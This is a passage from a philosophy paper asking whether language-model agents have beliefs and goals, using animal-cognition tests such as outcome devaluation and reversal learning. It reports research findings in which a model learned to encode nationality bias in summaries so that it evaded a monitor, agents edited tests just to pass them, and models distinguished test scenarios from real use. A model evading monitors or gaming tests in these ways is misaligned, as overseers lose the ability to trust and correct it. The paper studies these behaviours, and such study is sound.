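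One could also fairly accuse Strawson of assuming what he needs to prove, since he simply tells us that the Weather Watchers have beliefs. Still, his story is easy to understand, and anyone who thinks it is incoherent needs to explain why.

A less drastic response treats action as a normal part of belief that a believer can sometimes lack. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows this by identifying belief with a cluster of dispositions too open-ended to list in full. A Weather Watcher who expects rain would be surprised by a clear sky and would conclude that the ground will soon be wet. It therefore has some of the dispositions in the cluster, though not those that involve movement.

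Even if the Weather Watchers are possible, they show only that action may not be necessary for belief. Strawson invented them, so he can stipulate that they have thoughts and feelings, but nobody can settle by stipulation whether a real language model has them.

A closer human comparison is the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who was left almost completely paralysed by a stroke and dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. Nobody doubts that he had beliefs, although he could do very little except choose letters. His case suggests that text can be enough to express beliefs, but because he had already spent more than forty years seeing things, handling them and moving around, it doesn't show that text is enough to acquire them.

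### Models that only produce text

Davidson thought that language was necessary for belief, but not that fluent text was sufficient. Triangulation requires two creatures that respond to the same objects, but a text-only model is affected by objects such as trees only through what people have written about them. A sceptic could also compare the model to the missile, with the people who wrote its training text in place of the engineers.

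In one respect, though, a text-only model does better than a dog by Davidson's standards. He argued that nothing a dog does could show whether it thinks of a tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in the yard, but a model can easily treat these descriptions differently in its answers. A model can also produce a vast range of responses, and Davidson denied that the missile had beliefs partly because it lacked such a range.

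Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, places more weight on contact with the world. He thinks the word "belief" belongs in situations where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say or do. If you ask a friend whether a pot across the room is full of water, they can walk over, look inside and tell you, which a simple chatbot cannot do.

Shanahan describes a series of systems for which the word "belief" needs less and less qualification. The first is a bare language model, which only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. It does nothing by itself, and he thinks it is misleading to say that it has beliefs. A chatbot adds software that repeatedly selects tokens to form a reply and then waits for the user. Because a chatbot behaves, it is natural to say that it "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, but Shanahan would not say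 it has beliefs in the full sense, even if it conversed as well as a person. Less caution is needed for models that also accept images, less still for models that can retrieve web pages or run programs, and least for systems that control a robot or a character in a simulated world.

Shanahan's claims are about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He does not offer a theory of what belief is, so he isn't saying that a chatbot acquires beliefs the moment it gains access to a search engine.

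His series combines two kinds of improvement, and a model can have one without the other. A model that accepts images can learn more about the pot from a photograph, but only if someone sends it one, because it cannot decide to go and look. A model with a search tool and no camera can look for information when it needs some, even though it cannot see the pot. Looking for information is closer to what Heyes and Dickinson tested for in rats, because it can depend on what the action is expected to bring about.

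A text-only model can also get some evidence from what users tell it. If the user tells a chatbot that the pot is empty, the chatbot can stop saying that it is full. People also learn a great deal from what others tell them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Xie and colleagues that compared the early language model GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner. Both had to work out what a series of examples had in common and use it to produce the next response. GPT-2 learned quickly, much as the ideal reasoner did, and improved as it saw more examples. This shows that a model can use evidence that arrives as text, though someone else has to supply it.

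Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have the right dispositions to act. Their evidence on representation includes a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. A probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations, could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had apparently learned to keep track of the board from text alone. Whether that amounts to belief depends on what the model does with the information.

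Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text offers enough alternatives to count as a way of acting. They see no reason why a human being who could act only through text would lack beliefs or desires, and people now do much of what they do by typing. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. A later version, based on GPT-4, did not change its offers in this way, but it asked for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer.

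Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can use game theory when dealing with others. That seems to credit models with too much, since a model might offer more because it has learned what responders will accept, or because it is imitating talk of fairness from earlier in the conversation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change how much the model could gain from a higher offer and see whether its offer changed. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the dispositions that belief requires.

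Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much bolder. They begin by observing that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, then argue that mental abilities normally come together. Someone who answers correctly probably knows the answer, and someone who acts probably has a goal. By following such connections, they arrive at the "Whole Hog Thesis", that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and plans.

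Suppose Adam asks the language model Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid." Adam accepts that Claude has answered the question but denies that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we constantly infer what people know from their correct answers, as teachers do with tests. If Claude doesn't know the capital of Spain, they argue, its correct answer looks like a fluke, and we have no reason to rely on it for other capitals.

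That last step is too quick. Claude's answer could also be explained by its training text, which repeatedly links Spain with Madrid, and this explanation also gives us reason to expect correct answers about other capitals. But it doesn't rule out knowledge. Cappelen and Dever rightly object to arguments that move from "it predicts text" to "it only predicts text." A complete account of a person's brain cells might also explain their answer without showing that they lacked beliefs.

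They say they are offering evidence of belief, not a theory of what belief consists in. They argue that the text can therefore be evidence of belief even if something without a mind could in principle produce it. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him of murder, although he could be innocent.

How strong such evidence is depends on how often it would appear if the conclusion were false. In symbols, the odds of belief after seeing some behaviour E are:

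odds before × P(E given belief) / P(E given no belief)

Suppose a system with beliefs would give a certain set of answers with probability 0.95, and we start with even odds that a given system has beliefs. If a system without beliefs would give those answers with probability 0.01, the probability of belief rises to about 0.99. If it would give them with probability 0.6, the probability of belief rises only to about 0.61. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence against him because few innocent people are found that way. Nobody knows how likely a system without beliefs would be to give the answers after training on an enormous amount of human writing, but there is no reason to assume the probability is low.

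Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are excellent at detecting mental states, so the fact that many people think chatbots understand them is strong evidence that chatbots do. People developed this skill mainly with other people and animals, so it may be less reliable with chatbots. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. It also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories contain similar assumptions, so relying on those theories instead would not necessarily remove the bias.

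### If action is part of belief, or only evidence of it

If a disposition to act is part of belief, a text-only model can have beliefs in two ways. Its text may count as action, which is disputed even for the outputs of agents. Or the model may be like the paralysed woman, with dispositions it currently has no chance to show.

Researchers could test for such hidden dispositions by giving a model tools without further training. Suppose a model says that a certain function is in a certain file, and its task requires that function. If it opens the file as soon as it can, it was plausibly disposed to do so all along. If it first needs extensive training to connect what it says with what it does, it is more like a Weather Watcher that has just received a body, and its beliefs, if it has any, may have begun with that training. Counting such dispositions also avoids the odd result that a model gains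 beliefs as soon as it is connected to a search tool, even though its weights have not changed.

On this view, if a model kept saying that the function was in one file but nothing would ever lead it to act as if that were true, it would not believe what it said.

If action is only evidence of belief, a text-only model might have beliefs that affect only its text. Its failure to open a file would not count against this, because it can't open one. When a model with tools acts against its own statements, that is evidence that it doesn't believe them, but there could be another explanation, such as a goal the observer has overlooked.

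Actions would still provide evidence that conversation often does not. A chatbot that wrongly says a function is in a particular file can keep saying so until someone corrects it. An agent can discover the same mistake by opening the file, and an observer can see whether the agent then changes course.

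## Whether a tool call is an action, and whose goals and beliefs it shows

A tool call is only text until the surrounding software carries it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The text can be a request to call a predefined function, run a short program, or click the mouse on a screen (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). A sceptic could say that in all these cases the model has only said something, and the harness has acted.

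A tool call can be an action even though the model only produces text and other software carries it out. Someone who orders a kettle online also only types, and the shop's software and staff do the rest, but that person has still bought a kettle. Speech can be action even without a computer, since a person can make a bet by saying "I bet you five pounds". The useful distinction is between telling someone how things are and trying to bring something about. An attempt to bring something about usually succeeds only if the world is roughly as the agent takes it to be, so an observer can use the result to check whether the agent has the world roughly right.

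A tool call might be an attempt of this kind because it has effects outside the conversation, its results change what the agent does next, mistakes have serious consequences, and an expected outcome controls it.

### Effects, feedback and costs

When an agent orders a printer cable from a live shop, money leaves an account and someone packs a box. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls the ability to affect the world without someone else's help "efficacy". On this account, a language model that only outputs text has none, because a person has to act on what it writes. A program that plays a video game has a little, because it changes only a virtual environment.

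A chess move typed in a chat has no effect outside the chat unless the user moves a piece on a board. But people have long played chess by post, where a move written on a postcard changes the position under the rules, and the player cannot take it back.

Developers often test agents with simulated tools. An order to a simulated shop buys nothing, but the agent may receive the same text and make the same call as it would with a live shop. If so, the order is equally good evidence of the agent's beliefs in both cases, just as a pilot's handling of a flight simulator shows what the pilot believes about the controls. Outside effects determine what an agent has done, but they matter less to what its behaviour shows.

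An agent that suspects the shop is fake is an exception, because it might order a thousand cables without believing that anyone needs them. Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind looked into this kind of suspicion in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by asking four models whether prompts were likely to turn up in real use. Some prompts came from real users and others from MASK, a test of honesty that uses invented scenarios. Three of the four models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. The researchers caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

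Feedback is more closely connected with belief. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and can then no longer open it. They note that such feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and changes its weights only if developers later train it on a record of the interaction. A chess player also gets feedback when the opponent replies.

The source of the feedback matters. Suppose a chatbot without tools writes a search request and then writes the results too. Nothing outside the model could have contradicted it, so it has written a story about a search. A simulated tool that generates fictional results is only slightly better. If the tool generates a file containing the missing function wherever the agent looks, the agent cannot look in the wrong place, so its success is no evidence that it had a true belief.

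Invented tool results can still provide evidence about an agent's beliefs when they conflict with what the agent has done. Suppose an agent deletes a file, then asks to read it and receives its contents. If the agent expected the file to be gone, it should check whether the deletion worked, whereas an agent that was only producing a familiar sequence of commands might carry on without checking.

A mistaken order to the live shop wastes the user's money, not the agent's. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model cannot die or hurt itself through its actions. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) holds that utterances show genuine agency only if their consequences become part of the speaker's continuing life and shape what it does later. Many agents would fail this test, because a bad order leaves no trace in them after the session ends unless the harness saves a note.

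That is too strict a requirement for evidence of belief. A buyer who spends an employer's money, and will never hear how the purchase turned out, still shows what they think the employer's printer needs. A mistake only has to hinder what the buyer is trying to achieve. A bad chess move, for example, hurts the chances of a player who is trying to win, even if nothing else depends on the game. A system that isn't trying to achieve anything can't make such a mistake, so this feature depends on whether the agent has goals.

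### Control by an expected outcome

Heyes and Dickinson's tests were designed to show whether an expected outcome controls what a rat does. Dung describes this kind of control in a way that also applies to machines. A system with goal-directed control represents how valuable each outcome is and, separately, how likely each action is to produce it. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

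expected value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given the action) × value of the outcome

A system with habitual control instead learns a value for each action from how well that action has worked before, without representing its outcomes.

Suppose a cable is worth £20 to the user if it arrives by Friday and nothing if it arrives later. A fast shop charges £12 and delivers by Friday with probability 0.9, so ordering from it has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 12, or £6. A slow shop charges £5 and delivers by Friday with probability 0.5, for an expected value of £5. Systems with goal-directed control and systems with habitual control both choose the fast shop. Then the user finds an old cable that works badly, so a new one is now worth only £15, and the expected values fall to £1.50 for the fast shop and £2.50 for the slow one. A goal-directed system can switch to the slow shop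 at once. A habitual system keeps using the fast shop until experience changes the values it has stored.

The original order to the fast shop looks the same in both cases, so a single tool call cannot show which kind of control produced it. The same is true of a single chess move, which a model might type because that move often follows the previous ones in published games, or because the model has worked out what the move would lead to.

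Even a successful strategy can be hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model learned to assess loan applications. One copy summarised each application, and another read the summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but think only further investigation could settle the matter.

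In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems are agents if they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, but not if they were trained by supervised learning, which corrects each output against a given answer. Both kinds of system learn to respond differently to different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account. But Butlin points out that systems trained by reinforcement learning also learn to exploit how their outputs affect what they receive next.

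Language models are usually trained both to predict existing text and to earn rewards. During prediction training, the model's guess has no effect on how the passage continues. When developers reward an agent for completed repairs, opening a file can lead to a reward because of what it allows the agent to do next. Butlin's argument therefore seems to support calling a model an agent after it has been trained with rewards, but not after prediction training alone. Rewards can also produce habits, so it doesn't follow that the agent has goal-directed control.

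Dung reports that Butlin later argued that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent what their actions would lead to and so represent facts that count in favour of those actions. Dung thinks this shows only that the systems have goal-directed control. Acting for reasons may also require beliefs, in roughly Starzak and Newen's sense, and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and accept or reject them.

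Dung's standard seems too high for evidence of belief, since a dog could believe that a bone is under a hedge without being able to reflect on its reasons for digging. The definition of agency in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is closer to what we need. It requires that an agent can model what would happen if it acted in different ways.

### Unknown goals

Even if an expected outcome controls a tool call, we can infer a belief from the call only if we have some idea which outcome the agent wants. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes language models harder to interpret than animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and use that to work out its beliefs from its behavior. We don't know which drives to assume in a model, or whether it has any.

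Dung suggests that we can best predict sufficiently complex language models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Smith and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about a model's psychology from a goal like this. Natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes, but a fox stalking a rabbit isn't thinking about its genes. Similarly, training reduces a model's prediction errors, but we can't infer from this what the model is trying to do when it repairs a program.

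Smith and colleagues also find it hard to distinguish action from assertion in plain conversation. Catching someone acting against what they say is strong evidence that they are lying. But if a chatbot says one thing and later says the opposite, we have two statements and no obvious way to tell which one it believes.

In one of their examples, a user asks the model Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The letter alone could have come from ignorance, an attempt to mislead, or an attempt to refuse while obeying the instruction about format. The explanation counts against an attempt to mislead, because it reveals that the wrong answer was deliberate.

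Smith and colleagues suggest studying coding agents and other systems whose actions can contradict their statements. They also warn that an agent's behavior has more possible explanations in realistic tasks.

### Being given a goal and having one

One reply is that we know an agent's goals because they are in its instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly think that, for the agents in Smallville, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the agent's memory beginning "You desire that". These agents also considered their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a related proposal by Goldstein and Lederman that models want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also have whatever goals the prompt adds.

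But a system can be given a goal without having it. A new employee whose contract requires them to increase sales may care only about leaving at five. People also often adopt goals because others ask them to, so a goal that came from someone else can still be one's own. Dung treats the ability to develop new goals as part of autonomy, which is separate from having goals. On Dung's minimal standard, a system has a goal if it aims for the same state in many different situations and tries to maintain that state when something interferes.

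Models have met this standard imperfectly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. Most models estimated the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was their only task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The models were from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since, but the result still shows that a poor action may reflect a failure to use an ability rather than a false belief.

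An agent's goal can also change during a session. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, included agents that spent part of a long session pursuing a goal other than the one in their original instructions. The longer they did so, the more the goals they stated at the end departed from the original. Without other pressure, the agents that drifted almost always stated a mixture of the two goals. What they said generally matched what they did, so a researcher who relied only on the original instructions would have misread their behaviour.

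Instructions may also leave an agent room to choose. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), researchers let models set their own goals. The models differed from one another in what they pursued, and none explored with the range and variety that people did. So when instructions leave a choice open, we can't assume that the agent wants what a person would want.

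The model's activations can provide more direct evidence that it has a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that the activations of a model writing code could reveal an upcoming step, such as dividing something into two halves, several tokens before the model carried it out. Using the same internal pattern while the model was writing in another programming language could trigger the same step in different tokens. This suggests that the pattern represents what the code is meant to do, rather than just the next few words. But the finding concerns a small step, and an agent could represent each step without having a stable goal for the whole task.

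An agent's instructions are therefore a good first guess about its goal, but if the guess is wrong, we may infer the wrong belief. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent edits one of the tests. If the agent wants the program to work, the edit suggests that it thinks the test is wrong. But Smith and colleagues point out that training may teach models to alter tests just to pass them. If this agent learned to do that, the edit suggests only that it thinks the change will make the program pass.

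### What would hold the belief

If an agent's actions show a belief, something must have that belief. We need to know what has the belief before we can say that a statement and an action conflict, because two people who disagree are not contradicting themselves. Two copies of one model can work for different users at the same time, and one may have found a missing function while the other is still looking for it.

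Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for states that we can attribute to a system from its behaviour, leaving open whether they are real beliefs and desires. So even people who doubt that models have minds face the question of what has these states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and says too little about experience. But the mechanics are the right place to start when deciding which statements and actions to compare.

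One candidate for the holder of the goals and beliefs is the model itself, defined by its architecture and weights. Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chalmers rejects this candidate because the model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. The weights may store general information, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain. But when an agent finds that a function is missing from a file, the weights stay the same, and other copies of the model do not gain this information.

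The computer running the model is no better a candidate for having the goals and beliefs, because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers and many others therefore favor the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about what happens when a different model takes over partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same individual can continue, because it is a thread of successive instances that inherit the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a new individual begins, because the new model can't use the information that the first one stored. As a model processes each token, it stores numerical information that it can use when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at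 token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to the previous 100 tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A different model has to process the transcript again and build its own stored information.

Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with a rhyme. When Claude continued a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it began the next line. If another model had taken over after Claude wrote "His hunger", it might have ended the line with a different word, such as "habit".

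They also use this example against Jonathan Birch, who argues that the steps of a conversation share too little beyond the transcript and similar weights for any lasting individual to take part in it. The stored information connects the steps much more richly than Birch allows. For a coding agent, however, much of what matters is in the transcript. A new model can read in it that the function was missing from the first file, although a plan that the old model never wrote down may be lost.

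The goals and beliefs could also belong to a persona, a stable character with its own values and traits. Developers train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, but a long conversation or further training can produce a different character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Gilg and colleagues examined a pattern in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. When the model acted as the usual assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it adopted an evil persona, the pattern became strong for phishing. This suggests that at least some preferences belong to the persona rather than the whole model.

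The evidence about beliefs is more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found that a pattern tracking whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. But a new persona can still use information stored earlier in the conversation, including what the old persona learned. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker who kept his memories but whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. If an agent changes persona after searching a file for a function, it may want different things but still know that the function isn't there.

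A model can also play a role without changing its beliefs. Smith and colleagues found that models playing characters in the MASK scenarios almost always dropped the role when asked to stop. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about what it was. If a model readily drops a role, its actions in that role are better evidence of what the character would believe than of what the model believes.

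The last candidate is the whole system, including the harness and any notes it keeps. Van Duijn and colleagues compare these notes to the notebook in an argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person consistently relies on it as other people rely on memory. Suppose a coding agent writes down that a function is in a certain file, and the harness gives this note to a new session the next day. The first virtual instance has ended by then, so only the larger system could have held the belief overnight.

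Whether a note plays this role depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent goes straight to the named file whenever it needs the function, the note works much like a memory. If it first checks whether the note is correct, it treats the note more like advice from a colleague. Several agents may also share one set of notes, and a mistake could then lead them all to the wrong file. That alone wouldn't make them a single believer, just as people misled by the same office notice still have their own separate beliefs.

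## Whether agents adjust when goals or consequences change

Outcome devaluation can show whether a rat presses a lever because of what it expects to get. An experimenter could run much the same test on a language model agent.

### A devaluation test for an agent

Suppose an agent's task is to earn points using two tools, A and B. Every call to A returns a copper token, and every call to B returns a silver one. The agent can trade copper tokens for 5 points each and silver tokens for 4. It has to discover all this by trial and error, and after a while it mostly calls A.

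The experimenter then takes both tools away, hands the agent some tokens of each kind, and lets it trade them. Silver still brings 4 points, but copper now brings nothing. The experimenter then gives the tools back and records which one the agent calls first. Both tools now return only "done", so the agent learns nothing new from calling them.

The agent has never seen a call to A end in zero points. If it has stored only how many points a call to each tool has earned, its values are still 5 for A and 4 for B, and it will call A. To choose B for the right reason, it has to combine the fact that A brings copper with the separately learned fact that copper is now worthless. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine what they had learned about their pellets in the same way.

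The experiment also needs a control. Another copy of the agent gets the same training, but in the middle stage the token that loses its value is a third kind, which neither tool supplies. If this copy abandons A too, the agents were probably reacting to bad news in general. Unlike rats, copies of a model start out identical, but they choose their words partly at random, so the experimenter has to repeat the test many times.

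*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines a similar experiment for studying compulsive behaviour. It uses rewards to train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. If the rewards change the agent's weights, the training is closer to what the rats went through. If all the learning happens in one session, the weights stay fixed, and the record of every call and trade is still in the model's context when it chooses.

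They would also test whether the agent knows which outcome each response produces. Suppose the copy with long training keeps calling A. If it can still say that A brings copper, it is probably acting out of habit. If it can't, it may not know what A does, so its choice is little evidence of whether it would act on that knowledge.

Passing the test would not show how much the agent knows. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an animal could pass the early devaluation tests without a full model of its surroundings, by storing what each action eventually leads to. An experimenter can check for this by changing what an intermediate step leads to, instead of changing the value of an outcome. Suppose A returns a red box with a copper token inside, and B returns a blue box with a silver one. In the middle stage the agent only opens boxes, and finds that red boxes now hold silver and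 blue boxes hold copper. If copper is still worth more, the agent should switch to B, but an agent that had stored only "A leads to copper" would stay with A.

### Why telling the agent makes the test too easy

Writing "copper tokens are now worthless" in the agent's instructions would be simpler, but the agent could then pass by continuing the text as most writers would. Its training text describes many people who stop collecting things that have lost their value. This problem doesn't arise with rats, because they don't learn from text.

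Telling subjects that an outcome has lost its value is less of a problem when the subjects are people. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to respond for rewards just as well as healthy participants. When the researchers told everyone that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy participants did. People can evidently hear that an outcome is worthless and still work for it. It would also be informative if a language model agent did this, but we would learn much less if it stopped at once.

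Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking whether a result was too easy to predict. Before running the experiment, the researcher asks models from other developers to predict the result from the text that the tested model will read. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower again after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted both changes when asked how a person would score. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's scores whether it was in a state like anxiety or was continuing a familiar kind of text, since it would give the same answers in either case.

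The silent version with the tokens is better, but the trades still reach the agent as text, so a careful reader of the transcript could work out that B is now the better choice. For an agent whose weights have changed, Schulz and Scheuber address this problem by comparing it with an untrained copy that has only read about the training. If that copy behaves the same way, a description of the training was enough to produce the result.

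*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) makes a more radical proposal, to give the model no feedback in words. As the model moves through a maze, the experimenter adds a pattern of numbers to its activations: a large positive one for moves that reach "Gold", a large negative one for moves that reach "Mold", and a small negative one for ordinary steps. The experimenter then stops adding the patterns and sees where the model goes. After another round with the patterns reversed, a model that had learned from them should seek Mold and avoid Gold. The proposal has no results yet. Schulz and Scheuber point out that researchers usually derive such patterns from text, so it might not avoid the problem entirely.

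Schulz and Scheuber also report an earlier experiment in which they tested whether it affects a model when its actions bring about its rewards. They trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. The other copy was like a rat whose food arrives whether or not it presses a lever. In all sixteen pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on its actions later learned a new task faster. The result suggests that training can leave a lasting trace of whether actions had consequences, although Schulz and Scheuber have not yet compared these models with copies that only read about the training.

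### Rotated boards and useless keys

Comparisons between models and animals can underestimate or overestimate a subject's abilities. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall that dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. In the tests, a researcher put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, and left the reward there. The container turned out to be distracting the dogs. Language models have likewise looked bad at arithmetic because they read common numbers such as 100 as single tokens, which makes long sums harder. People made the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner.

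Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in a grid world, a square board of cells presented as text. To address the problem with tokens, they represented each cell with exactly one token. Different symbols marked walls, open space, the agent and the goal. At every turn, the model received the whole board and chose to move up, down, left or right. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

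The researchers made 300 boards, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from fully open to mazes. They ran the agent ten times on each board, stopping a run once the agent had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. Every move on the open boards was one that a perfect player might have made, compared with about two thirds of moves in the mazes.

They then rotated each board by 90 degrees, reflected it, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how often the agent reached the goal or how well it moved. A rat that had only learned to turn left would go wrong in a rotated maze, so the result counts against the idea that the model relied on a fixed preference for certain directions.

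But the agent had no chance to form a habit on the original board, and it could see the whole new layout. Rotating the board also doesn't change what each move does. Hershberger's chicks faced a harder problem, because walking towards the food cup made it move away. The equivalent for this agent would be a board that looks normal but on which "up" moves it down. The agent would have to notice the change from the results of its moves.

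The boards with keys come closer to testing a change in value. On some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to collect a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% of them.

They also report that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the key. But about 97% of its moves were optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. It is also unclear how often a non-optimal move would have gone towards the key by chance.

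In a third arrangement, the agent could take either of two equally short routes, one of which passed through a useless key. It collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these boards and 75.5% of runs on matching boards without the key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, since players often collect keys in games. The instructions may have strengthened this association, because they explained at length that a key opens doors. The key seems to have attracted the agent somewhat as a signal for food attracts a pigeon. Still, the agent left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, so its behavior depended largely on whether the key was useful. A test closer to outcome devaluation would give the agent many boards with doors in one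 session and then, without mentioning the change, one board with no door.

GPT-OSS-20B was far weaker than the agents in use by late 2026, and the researchers had to run it at a low reasoning setting because otherwise it often failed to finish. A stronger model might ignore the key altogether. But when most of the board was hidden until the agent came near, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen.

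### When a choice stops working

Psychologists use reversal learning to test whether a subject stops making a choice that used to be rewarded. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. On each of 250 trials, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 gold coins. In some phases, choosing one planet won 80% of the time and choosing the other won 20%. In other phases, these odds were reversed, or each choice won half the time. A phase ended when the model had mostly settled on the target planet, usually the better one, or after 16 trials. The model saw the full history of its choices and results.

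The table gives the results when the phases came in a fixed order. The human figures come from a separate study, so the comparison is rough.

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old choice after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 |

Staying after a loss can be the right choice, because even the better planet loses one time in five. If we ignore the phases in which the planets are equal, a player who is 90% sure of being on the better planet has odds of 9 to 1. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so one loss cuts the odds to 9 to 4, and a second cuts them to 9 to 16. The player should stay after one loss and leave after two. After a reversal, losses on the old planet outnumber wins by an average of 0.6 per trial, so losses take about 3.3 trials (2/0.6) to lead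 by two. People took roughly that long to leave. Gemini and GPT-5.2 took about twice as long, and DeepSeek about six times as long. DeepSeek won only 84 of its 250 trials, while random guessing would have won about 125.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the choices. In this rule, each result moves the value of the chosen planet part of the way towards that result:

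new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

For DeepSeek, the best-fitting learning rate was 0.42 after a win and only 0.03 after a loss, so losses barely changed its estimates. Gemini's two rates were about equal, and it was slow to adjust because it very consistently chose the option with the higher estimated value, even when the difference was small. Slow adjustment can therefore have different causes, although the researchers warn against reading these numbers as literal facts about the models' minds.

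In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people and three macaques did an easier version of the task, in which the right choice was always rewarded and the wrong one never was. People typically made one mistake after a reversal and then switched, while the macaques adjusted gradually over several trials. If we credit macaques with beliefs, we have no reason to deny that GPT-5.2 has beliefs because it took seven trials to adjust in a noisier task.

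Getting food by not pecking made Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon start pecking again. The models also avoided this kind of reversal. All three repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, so after succeeding with the new planet, they usually chose it again.

Two features of the task limit what it shows about agents. The instructions said the better planet might change several times, so the models did not have to discover this themselves. They also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, whereas agents often write out their reasoning before they act.

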